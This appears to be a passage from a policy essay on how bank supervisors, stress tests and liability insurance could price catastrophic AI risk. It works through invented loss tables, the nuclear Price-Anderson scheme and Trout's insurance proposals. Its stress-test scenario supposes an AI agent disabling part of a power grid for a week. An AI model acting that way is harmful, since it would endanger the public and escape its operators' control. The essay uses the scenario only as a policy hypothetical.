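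**Capital add-ons.** A supervisor can require a bank to hold more capital if the standard rules miss a risk the bank runs. This could make a loan to an AI developer noticeably more expensive, as in the earlier example where a higher risk weight added 40 basis points. But the supervisor would have to justify the add-on by the risk to the bank. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee can also direct that banks hold more capital against lending to a whole sector, but only for property lending and lending within the financial sector.

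General policy, however, is moving toward lower capital requirements. Radar Digital's *BoE warns about AI debt and proposes reducing capital requirements* (2026) reports that the Bank of England announced lower requirements for British banks alongside its November warning about AI debt, which could allow £175 billion of extra lending. The change came from a broad review of bank capital that was not about AI, and a supervisor could still require extra capital for a particular risk.

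### An AI stress test

The Bank of England is already adding AI to its tests of how financial firms would withstand cyberattacks and outages. A test modelled on climate stress tests would go further and trace the effects of an AI disaster through the economy to banks' loans. In one possible scenario, an AI agent disables part of a large country's power grid for a week, investigators cannot establish why, and governments order developers to switch off their leading models for six months. The damage to the grid would correspond to physical risk in the climate tests, the resulting lawsuits to liability risk, and the shutdown of the models to transition risk.

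The losses would reach banks in several steps:

1. Developers lose most of their income but still owe rent on data centers and payments for chips.
2. Some of them default, and the owners of the data centers then struggle to repay their own loans.
3. AI shares collapse, and hedge funds that bought them with borrowed money sell other assets to repay the banks.
4. Lenders become cautious and charge every company more.
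5. Companies that lost power, or that cannot work without the models, lay off staff and fall behind on their debts.

For each group of borrowers, the bank would estimate

loss = amount lent × rise in the chance of default × share lost after a default.

A hypothetical bank has $500 billion of risk-weighted assets and $60 billion of capital, a ratio of 12%. The figures in this example are invented, except for the rise of 350 basis points in credit spreads, which comes from the Bank of England. That rise would reduce the value of bonds with an average life of about four years by roughly 4 × 3.5%, or 14%.

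| Bank's exposure | Amount | Rise in chance of default | Share lost after default | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loans to AI developers | $2 billion | 30 points | 60% | $0.36 billion |
| Loans for data centers and chips | $10 billion | 20 points | 40% | $0.80 billion |
| Loans to hedge funds and credit funds | $20 billion | 5 points | 40% | $0.40 billion |
| Loans to other companies | $150 billion | 2 points | 45% | $1.35 billion |
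| Loans to households | $200 billion | 0.5 points | 30% | $0.30 billion |
| Company bonds | $10 billion | Price falls by 14% | | $1.40 billion |
| Total | $392 billion | | | $4.61 billion |

The bank's capital would fall to $55.4 billion and its ratio to about 11.1%, still above the required 10%. The bank would pass, and the supervisor might reasonably conclude that the financial system could cope.

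The test might slightly change the price of the developers' loans. If the bank put the chance of such a disaster at 1% a year, it would want another 18 basis points from the developers (1% × 30% × 60%), or $3.6 million a year on $2 billion. French banks added a similar amount, 16 basis points, for high emitters after their climate pilot.

Refusing to lend to the developers would save the bank only $0.36 billion of the $4.61 billion it would lose. Most of its losses would come from other customers and would occur no matter who financed the developers. A bank that took the test seriously would therefore protect itself better by lending less to hedge funds or selling some bonds than by asking how developers test their models.

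The scenario also affects every developer at once, so a bank would have no reason to offer a careful developer a better rate unless the supervisor assumed that governments would spare some models. The supervisor would then need a standard for deciding which ones. Climate tests usually compare several scenarios, so a supervisor could add one in which a licensing law gradually restricts the most dangerous models. The difference between the two sets of losses would estimate how much more banks would lose if governments waited for an accident before acting. A finance ministry might find that figure more persuasive than any surcharge.

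### What the test would leave out

Suppose the blackout killed 100,000 people, and a fifth of them each owed the bank $10,000 that it could not recover. The test would count these deaths only as a $200 million loss to the bank, or 0.3% of its capital. American agencies that judge safety rules value preventing one death at roughly $10 million or more, so they would value preventing all of these deaths at about $1 trillion.

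The COVID-19 pandemic showed this gap. The disease killed millions of people, yet British and euro-area banks had higher capital ratios at the end of 2020 than a year earlier. Governments had supported borrowers, and supervisors had told banks not to pay dividends. The financial system stayed stable by the usual measures, so a supervisor who had foreseen the pandemic perfectly might still have seen little need to raise capital requirements.

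A shorter list of borrowers' losses would also leave out the effects inside the bank. Many banks use AI to write software and detect fraud, and the Bank of England expects them to rely on it more to find and fix flaws. A forced halt would take those tools away, while criminals could keep using open-weight models, which anyone can download and no government can recall. According to the Bank, these may trail the best closed models by only four to eight months, and users can often remove their safeguards easily. A halt could therefore leave banks worse defended for a time. Supervisors could test for this risk separately by asking each bank to show that it could operate for six months without any one developer's models.

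### Allies of safety or protectors of banks?

The case for involving stability authorities is strongest for cyberattacks, where banks and the public mostly need the same protection. A model that cannot easily break into a bank probably cannot easily break into a hospital or a power company either. Financial authorities also have influence that safety researchers lack. Bailey wrote to ministers who control national budgets, and Anthropic agreed to brief the Board at his request. If governments responded to his appeal for safe release by requiring tests before a dangerous model came out, people outside finance would benefit too.

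But an authority can often protect banks more easily by asking the developer to give them early access to a model than by delaying its release. Anthropic and OpenAI both gave early access to selected organisations, including some financial institutions. The European Systemic Risk Board largely objects that European institutions received this access late and unevenly. Wider early access would make finance safer, but a small hospital with old software would stay exposed, and the developer would not have to make the model any less dangerous.

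Stability authorities might even resist a shutdown needed for safety. In 2008 governments rescued banks because they thought the economy could not withstand their collapse. If payments and fraud checks came to depend on one developer's models, a central bank could argue for keeping the models on regardless of the safety evidence. The authorities' current concern about lost access suggests that this danger is realistic.

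The same powers could prevent it. If supervisors made every bank able to work without its main AI supplier, and made designated suppliers plan for a sudden withdrawal, a government that needed to halt a model would have one less reason to hesitate. These measures are probably the most useful thing financial authorities can do about catastrophic AI risk under their present mandates. They don't require agreement on the probability of disaster or investors who demand a higher return for bearing that risk, and supervisors can justify them on bank safety alone. Someone else would still need the authority and evidence to order the halt.

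## Insurance and liability for AI catastrophes

A liability insurer pays for harm that its customer does to other people, so it has to estimate that harm before setting a price. Lenders can ignore the harm unless it threatens repayment. Insurance is therefore the part of finance best suited to pricing a danger to the public. But an insurer considers only the damages its customer would legally owe, up to the policy limit. How much of the danger it prices therefore depends largely on liability rules that legislators have yet to write.

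### How an insurer can influence a developer

An insurer's most obvious tool is the premium, the yearly price of cover. In its simplest form,

premium = p × L + costs + a charge for uncertainty,

where p is the yearly chance of a claim and L is its average size. Suppose a developer buys $2 billion of cover and has a 2% chance each year of an accident that uses all of it. The expected claim is $40 million. If better security halves the chance, an insurer that knows this can lower the premium by $20 million. The developer saves that money every year, whether or not an accident would have happened.

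Insurers can also set deductibles, send inspectors, require particular safeguards or refuse coverage. Cyber insurers, for example, have required customers to use multi-factor authentication. Some insurers also fund safety research. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) describes how American property insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories in 1894, when electrical equipment was causing fires. Its mark became a practical test of whether a product was insurable, and building codes later adopted some of its standards.

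All of this depends on developers wanting insurance. A developer that can legally operate without it can respond to a high premium or an unwelcome inspection by going uninsured.

### Why catastrophic AI risk is hard to insure

Car insurers can learn from millions of past accidents, but insurers of AI have no past catastrophes to learn from, and data on smaller AI accidents goes out of date quickly. According to Trout and colleagues, the length of task that an AI agent can complete unaided doubles about every four months. At that pace, a claim from a year ago involved systems that could handle tasks only an eighth as long.

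Insurers also rely on claims being unrelated. Suppose an insurer sells $10 million of cover to each of 1,000 businesses that use AI agents, and each business has a 1% chance a year of claiming the full amount. The insurer expects ten claims a year, costing $100 million. If the accidents are unrelated, it will get more than 20 claims in a year less than once every 500 years, so $200 million would nearly always be enough. If all the businesses use one model and fail together, the expected cost is the same, but the insurer has a 1% chance each year of owing $10 billion. Three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of business deployments.

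The largest losses would exceed what the insurance industry could pay. Trout puts the surplus of all American property and casualty insurers at about $1.1 trillion, which also has to cover hurricanes and car crashes. The catastrophe in the starting example would cost $10 trillion. A loss that large is plausible, since according to the 2026 plan by Trout and colleagues, the direct health losses from COVID-19 exceeded $10 trillion in the United States alone.

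Insurers would also have to guess who would be liable. A court might blame the developer, the business that deployed the model or the person who gave it instructions. Long delays before claims arrive make this harder. Lawsuits from workers who breathed asbestos in the 1950s and 1960s reached insurers decades later. Deliberate misuse is even harder to price, because the insurer would have to predict what criminals will do as well as what the model can do.

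### What insurers do now

Most insurance for AI accidents is unintentional. Policies for cyberattacks, professional mistakes and general liability often don't mention AI, so they may cover it by default. Trout and colleagues report that this "silent" cover made up more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents in March 2026. An insurer that doesn't know it is covering AI can't charge for the risk or ask about safeguards.

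Insurers have begun to remove this cover. The Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, filed clauses that let them exclude generative AI from general liability policies starting in January 2026. W. R. Berkley, Cincinnati Financial and Philadelphia Insurance filed their own exclusions, and regulators have approved more than 80% of such forms. These exclusions mainly affect businesses that use AI. Those businesses might become more cautious or require developers by contract to bear the losses, but they might also carry the risk themselves.

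A few insurers sell policies specifically for AI. They cover losses from things such as invented answers, leaked data and copyright claims, with limits of up to $50 million. A $50 million policy would pay at most 0.25% of a $20 billion claim.

Frontier developers can also claim on ordinary business policies. Trout thinks these probably cover most of the small accidents so far, but almost certainly exclude war-like acts, radiological harm and the failure of critical infrastructure. The last exclusion would apply to an attack on a power grid. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks, though one person familiar with the policy said the amount was much lower. Even $300 million is far below the $20 billion that commercial insurers might be able to provide.

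### The American nuclear scheme

Nuclear power is the usual model for improving insurance and liability for AI catastrophes. Electricity companies were largely unwilling to build reactors without affordable insurance, which insurers were unwilling to sell. Congress responded in 1957 with the Price-Anderson Act, which requires operators to carry insurance, directs claims to them and caps their liability.

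The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses and inspects US nuclear plants, says in *Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* that each reactor site must have $500 million of private cover. In January 2024 this rose from $450 million, according to the American Nuclear Society. If an accident costs more, the operator of every large reactor in the country contributes, whether or not its reactor was involved. The maximum contribution is about $158 million for each of 95 reactors (Congressional Research Service, 2025). A court can trigger a further 5% if it finds that claims may exceed the private cover and these contributions combined, according to the Commission.

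| Source of money | Maximum for each contributor | Total for one accident |
|---|---|---|
| Private insurance for the site | $500 million | $0.5 billion |
| Payments by all reactors after the accident | $158 million | $15.0 billion |
| Surcharge on those payments | $7.9 million | $0.75 billion |
| Further relief from Congress | No fixed sum | No fixed sum |

The fixed amounts total a little over $16 billion. Congress has promised only to decide whether victims need more. The Japanese government estimated in 2016 that the Fukushima disaster would cost about $190 billion, though much of that was for dismantling the plant and cleaning up, which liability insurance might not cover.

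The private insurance gives nuclear operators a financial reason to be careful. American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of insurance companies, sends engineers to inspect each plant and can add a surcharge based on what they find. The payments operators owe after an accident don't depend on how careful each has been. But each could lose $158 million per reactor because of another operator's mistake, which gives them a reason to watch one another.

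They began to do this seriously only after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. The industry then created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and shares good practice, and a mutual insurer, which its customers own. Operators must belong to the institute to buy the mutual's cover, and the institute's inspections affect their premiums. Trout describes how the institute once got a plant owner's chief executive dismissed by sharing damaging information with the government regulator.

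The Three Mile Island plant had liability insurance, so insurance alone did not prevent the accident. Insurers also cannot be given all the credit for later improvements, because the regulator's power to revoke licences gives plants another reason to improve. But insurers seem to have judged the danger well. A 1981 study inferred from their premiums that they expected a serious accident about once in 400 years of operating a reactor, while a government-commissioned report had estimated once in 20,000. A 1992 review of actual accidents found the insurers' figure more accurate.

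### Strict, limited and exclusive liability

*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout 2024) proposes applying much of this model to frontier developers. The rules would cover events that caused, or easily could have caused, catastrophic losses. Liability would be strict, so a developer would pay even if it had taken reasonable care. It would also be exclusive, so victims could claim from the developer but not from its customers or suppliers. The rules would cap liability and require developers to buy insurance.

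Under exclusive liability, insurers don't have to set money aside for the same accident under several companies' policies. It also gives customers less reason to be careful, but Trout argues that customers can do less to prevent harm as models act more independently. The cap exists because unlimited cover would be unaffordable. Trout also thinks that raising it much above, say, $200 billion would lead developers to do less work rather than take more care.

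The cap matters a great deal. The table applies different rules to the starting example, a 0.5% yearly chance of $10 trillion of harm, assuming that premiums equal expected claims and that someone can supply the cover.

| Rule | Yearly cost to a $1 trillion developer | Yearly cost to a $100 billion developer |
|---|---|---|
| Developer pays one time in five, no insurance | $1 billion | $0.1 billion |
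| Strict liability, no cap, no insurance | $5 billion | $0.5 billion |
| Strict liability, $200 billion cap, compulsory insurance | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| Strict liability, $20 billion cap, compulsory insurance | $0.1 billion | $0.1 billion |

For the larger developer, strict liability makes payment five times as likely, but the $200 billion cap makes the payment a fifth as large, so its expected cost stays the same. The smaller developer's cost rises tenfold because the insurer charges for harm the company could not pay for itself. With a $20 billion cap, which is closer to what private insurers could cover, the larger developer's expected cost would be lower than without the reform.

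Trout wanted a liability cap well above what developers could pay, which was easier to achieve in 2024. Anthropic alone is now worth several times $200 billion, so a $200 billion cap could protect its shareholders from losses that ordinary law might impose.

### Government as insurer of last resort

The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed using punitive damages to make developers pay for harm that nobody can insure. If a small accident showed that a developer had risked something much worse, the court would award damages for that risk too. For example, if one in every hundred accidents of some kind would become a $1 trillion catastrophe, the court would add about $10 billion to the damages for each smaller accident.

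Trout (2024) objects in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* that this may violate constitutional limits on punitive damages and that suitable warning accidents may be hard to find. Courts' estimates would also vary so much that a developer might gain more by spending on lawyers than on safety engineers.

Trout would instead have the government charge developers in advance. Any company training a model above a certain amount of computing would pay a fee for each training run, and the government would act as insurer of last resort. An agency would estimate the harm from various disasters, and experts would estimate their likelihood in regular surveys. If the fee matched the full expected harm, the developer in the starting example would pay $50 billion a year, and would save $25 billion by halving the risk. Unlike a damages award, the fee could reflect the risk of extinction, because the developer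 would pay it before any disaster. But such a fee would be a tax on risk, and would not need investors or insurers.

The survey would include developers, who know most about their models but would want to understate the risk. Trout suggests a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum, which rewards answers that prove more common than respondents predicted. The main part of the score is

ln(share who gave the answer ÷ share that respondents predicted).

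If 30% of experts choose an answer and the group predicted 15%, each expert who chose it scores ln 2, or about 0.69. In theory, honest answers score better if most other people are honest, because someone who holds an opinion should expect others to underestimate how common it is. Trout would also impose fines for collusion, make sure independent experts outnumbered developers, and possibly ignore a developer's answers when setting that developer's fee.

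Trout criticises earlier nuclear fees for depending on a plant's maximum output, which gave operators no reason to run the plant more carefully. The AI fee, which would depend on computing power, would have a similar fault unless the survey also covered each developer's safeguards.

Some of the money would pay for safety research, which developers may neglect because rivals can copy the results. The government would top up their contributions so that

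total funding = (√c₁ + √c₂ + …)²,

where each c is one developer's contribution. A project that gets $16 million from one developer receives no top-up. If four developers give $4 million each, the project receives $64 million, of which the government adds $48 million. The formula favours research that several developers consider useful.

### When insurers make an industry safer

In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout examines why some insurers reduce harm and others do not. Insurers can reduce harm only if companies take too little care to begin with, for reasons the insurer does not share, such as racing competitors or being too optimistic. The insurer must also find it worthwhile to prevent harm, which is more likely if it has a few large customers with very large policies, specialises in the industry or is owned by its customers, and faces little competition. Strict liability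 helps too, because under negligence an insurer can save money by helping its customer look blameless.

| Insurance | What insurers did | Conditions that helped or hindered |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear accidents | Inspected plants and adjusted premiums | A specialist insurer, large policies and strict liability |
| Car accidents | Funded crash tests and lobbied for airbags | A few insurers with most of the market |
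| Large pollution accidents | Appear to have reduced harm overall | Losses large enough to justify the effort |
| Cyberattacks | Sometimes hired lawyers who kept damaging findings secret | Changing threats and room to avoid blame |
| Asbestos | Faced claims decades after the exposure | Too long a delay for premiums to change behaviour |
| Terrorism before 2001 | Usually covered it at no extra cost | Failure to foresee an attack on that scale |

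The September 2001 attacks cost insurers $32.5 billion, and many then stopped covering terrorism or charged far more for it. The premium per dollar of cover at Chicago's O'Hare Airport rose more than 275-fold. Trout concludes that insurers can price a recognised danger even with little data, but do badly with dangers they have not thought of. This is mildly encouraging for AI, since experts have already described many possible catastrophes.

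The evidence comes mostly from theory and case studies, and Trout does not estimate how much harm insurers prevented. Nuclear power also met nearly all the conditions at once, so it is hard to tell which ones mattered.

Trout sees great potential for insurers to help with large frontier AI accidents that harm outsiders. The company that most underestimates the danger may lead the race for market share, and one company's disaster could ruin the whole industry's reputation. Insurers can add much less on everyday product failures, because customers already leave companies whose products fail. But the industry falls short on other conditions for insurance to work well, since its technology changes quickly, criminals can misuse it and liability is unclear. Trout therefore expects little benefit unless governments make catastrophe cover compulsory and design the requirement carefully.

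### A mutual and catastrophe bonds

Trout would require only the most advanced developers to buy $2 billion or more of cover for specified catastrophes. They could not use a captive, a subsidiary that insures only its parent, because it would be unlikely to challenge the parent's judgement. Requiring many companies to buy perhaps $100 million of general AI cover would be a poor design, because insurers would compete for the business, spend little time on each customer and exclude catastrophes where they could.

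Insurers told Trout that cover of up to a few hundred million dollars might cost 6% to 10% of the limit each year. At the same rates, $2 billion of cover would cost $120 million to $200 million a year, and a 25% discount would save a safer developer $30 million to $50 million a year. That saving could pay for useful testing, but not for the $2 billion pause in the earlier example. The threat of being refused cover would be a much stronger incentive than the discount. If a developer could not legally train a model without insurance, the insurer's approval would in effect be a licence.

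Trout expects the insurance market to fail at coverage limits much above $500 million, so higher coverage would have to come from another source. Developers could form a mutual insurer. If they failed to agree on one, the government could force insurers to form a pool.

The 2026 plan by Trout and colleagues develops the idea of a mutual that would insure frontier developers against catastrophe, pay for safety research and oversee its members. Reinsurers, catastrophe bonds and the government would provide further cover. The law could also make the other developers pay damages that a bankrupt member could not. The authors include people from insurers, OpenAI and Anthropic, though not all of them endorse every claim. Trout's employer would benefit from a larger insurance market.

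A mutual for AI would have few members. Six developers would have to promise $2.5 billion each to match the $15 billion that the nuclear scheme can collect from the operators of 95 reactors. The largest developers could afford this, but they would have to pay just as an AI disaster was reducing their sales and share prices. Members might also hesitate to expel a powerful rival, or be too ready to exclude a newcomer.

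The AI Frontiers article proposes that developers issue catastrophe bonds, which bring in money from outside the industry. These bonds are expensive because investors must set aside the full amount in advance. A bond that provides $1 billion of cover ties up $1 billion, while an insurer can use the same capital to support many unrelated policies. Catastrophe bonds supply only about 0.5% of cyber cover. Trout and colleagues also doubt that the bonds alone would reveal a reliable price for AI risk. Investors know much less about the models than developers do, so someone would still have to inspect the developer.

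### Does insurance weaken care?

A company may be less careful if somebody else will pay for its accidents, a problem economists call moral hazard. The $1 trillion developer in the earlier example has a 2% yearly chance of a $20 billion accident, for which it would have to pay four times out of five. Without insurance, halving that chance saves it $160 million a year on average. With full cover at a fixed premium, it saves nothing. If it must pay the first $5 billion of any claim, it saves $40 million. Full cover would preserve the whole incentive only if the insurer noticed the improvement and lowered the yearly premium by $160 million.

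Trout accepts that insurance can make policyholders less careful, and cites evidence that car insurance has increased traffic deaths. The reply is that developers already have little financial incentive to prevent the worst catastrophes, so insurance can't reduce it much. In the starting example, the owners bear only 2% of the expected social cost. Insurance could remove at most the incentive created by that 2%, while inspections and policy conditions might add more care than the cover takes away. An insurer with billions at stake also has good reason to look for problems before an accident. The objection is much stronger for smaller accidents that a rich developer could pay for itself.

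The reply holds only if insurers can recognise a safe developer. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who study cyber insurance, doubt that they can, because cyber insurers have struggled to price the risk of individual companies. Trout answers that even a crude premium, based on a developer's size and where customers use its models, would discourage the developer from expanding too fast. That is true, but a careful developer would then pay as much as a reckless one of the same size. Insurers could still require safeguards if they knew which ones worked.

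### What compulsory cover would tell lenders and supervisors

Compulsory insurance could give other financiers information that company reports do not provide. A rating agency could subtract a developer's cover from a plausible claim to estimate what the developer would still owe. A bank could check whether an insurer had refused cover or imposed unusual conditions. Lenders could also compare premiums. If two developers paid $80 million and $160 million a year for the same $2 billion policy, lenders would learn that an insurer that had inspected both considered the second far riskier. Unless the insurer was selling at a loss, they could also infer that it put the second developer's yearly chance of a full claim at no more than 8%.

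The law would have to require developers to publish these figures. If a mutual charged every member the same rate, its premiums would not show which members were safer, and a single insurer would provide only one opinion of the risk. The premium would also not reflect any harm above the policy's limit. Insurance could also help a dangerous developer borrow, because cover that protects the company from claims also protects its lenders.

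Insurance supervisors could gather better information before any law made cover compulsory. Trout and colleagues want them to collect figures on AI policies, premiums and claims, commission catastrophe scenarios, and tell insurers to end silent cover by a set date. They mention Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority, which is part of the Bank of England, and the association of American state regulators. Supervisors would also have to check that a new mutual could pay its claims. European rules generally require an insurer to hold enough capital to cover a loss expected once in 200 years, and for AI the size of that loss would be largely guesswork.

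Insurance supervisors' main duty is to keep insurers able to pay their customers. An insurer that excludes AI catastrophes is safer than one that covers them, so a prudent supervisor may welcome exclusions that leave victims unprotected. Supervisors also cannot normally make developers liable for a catastrophe or force them to buy cover. A legislature would have to do both, and decide who pays for harm above the limit of that cover.
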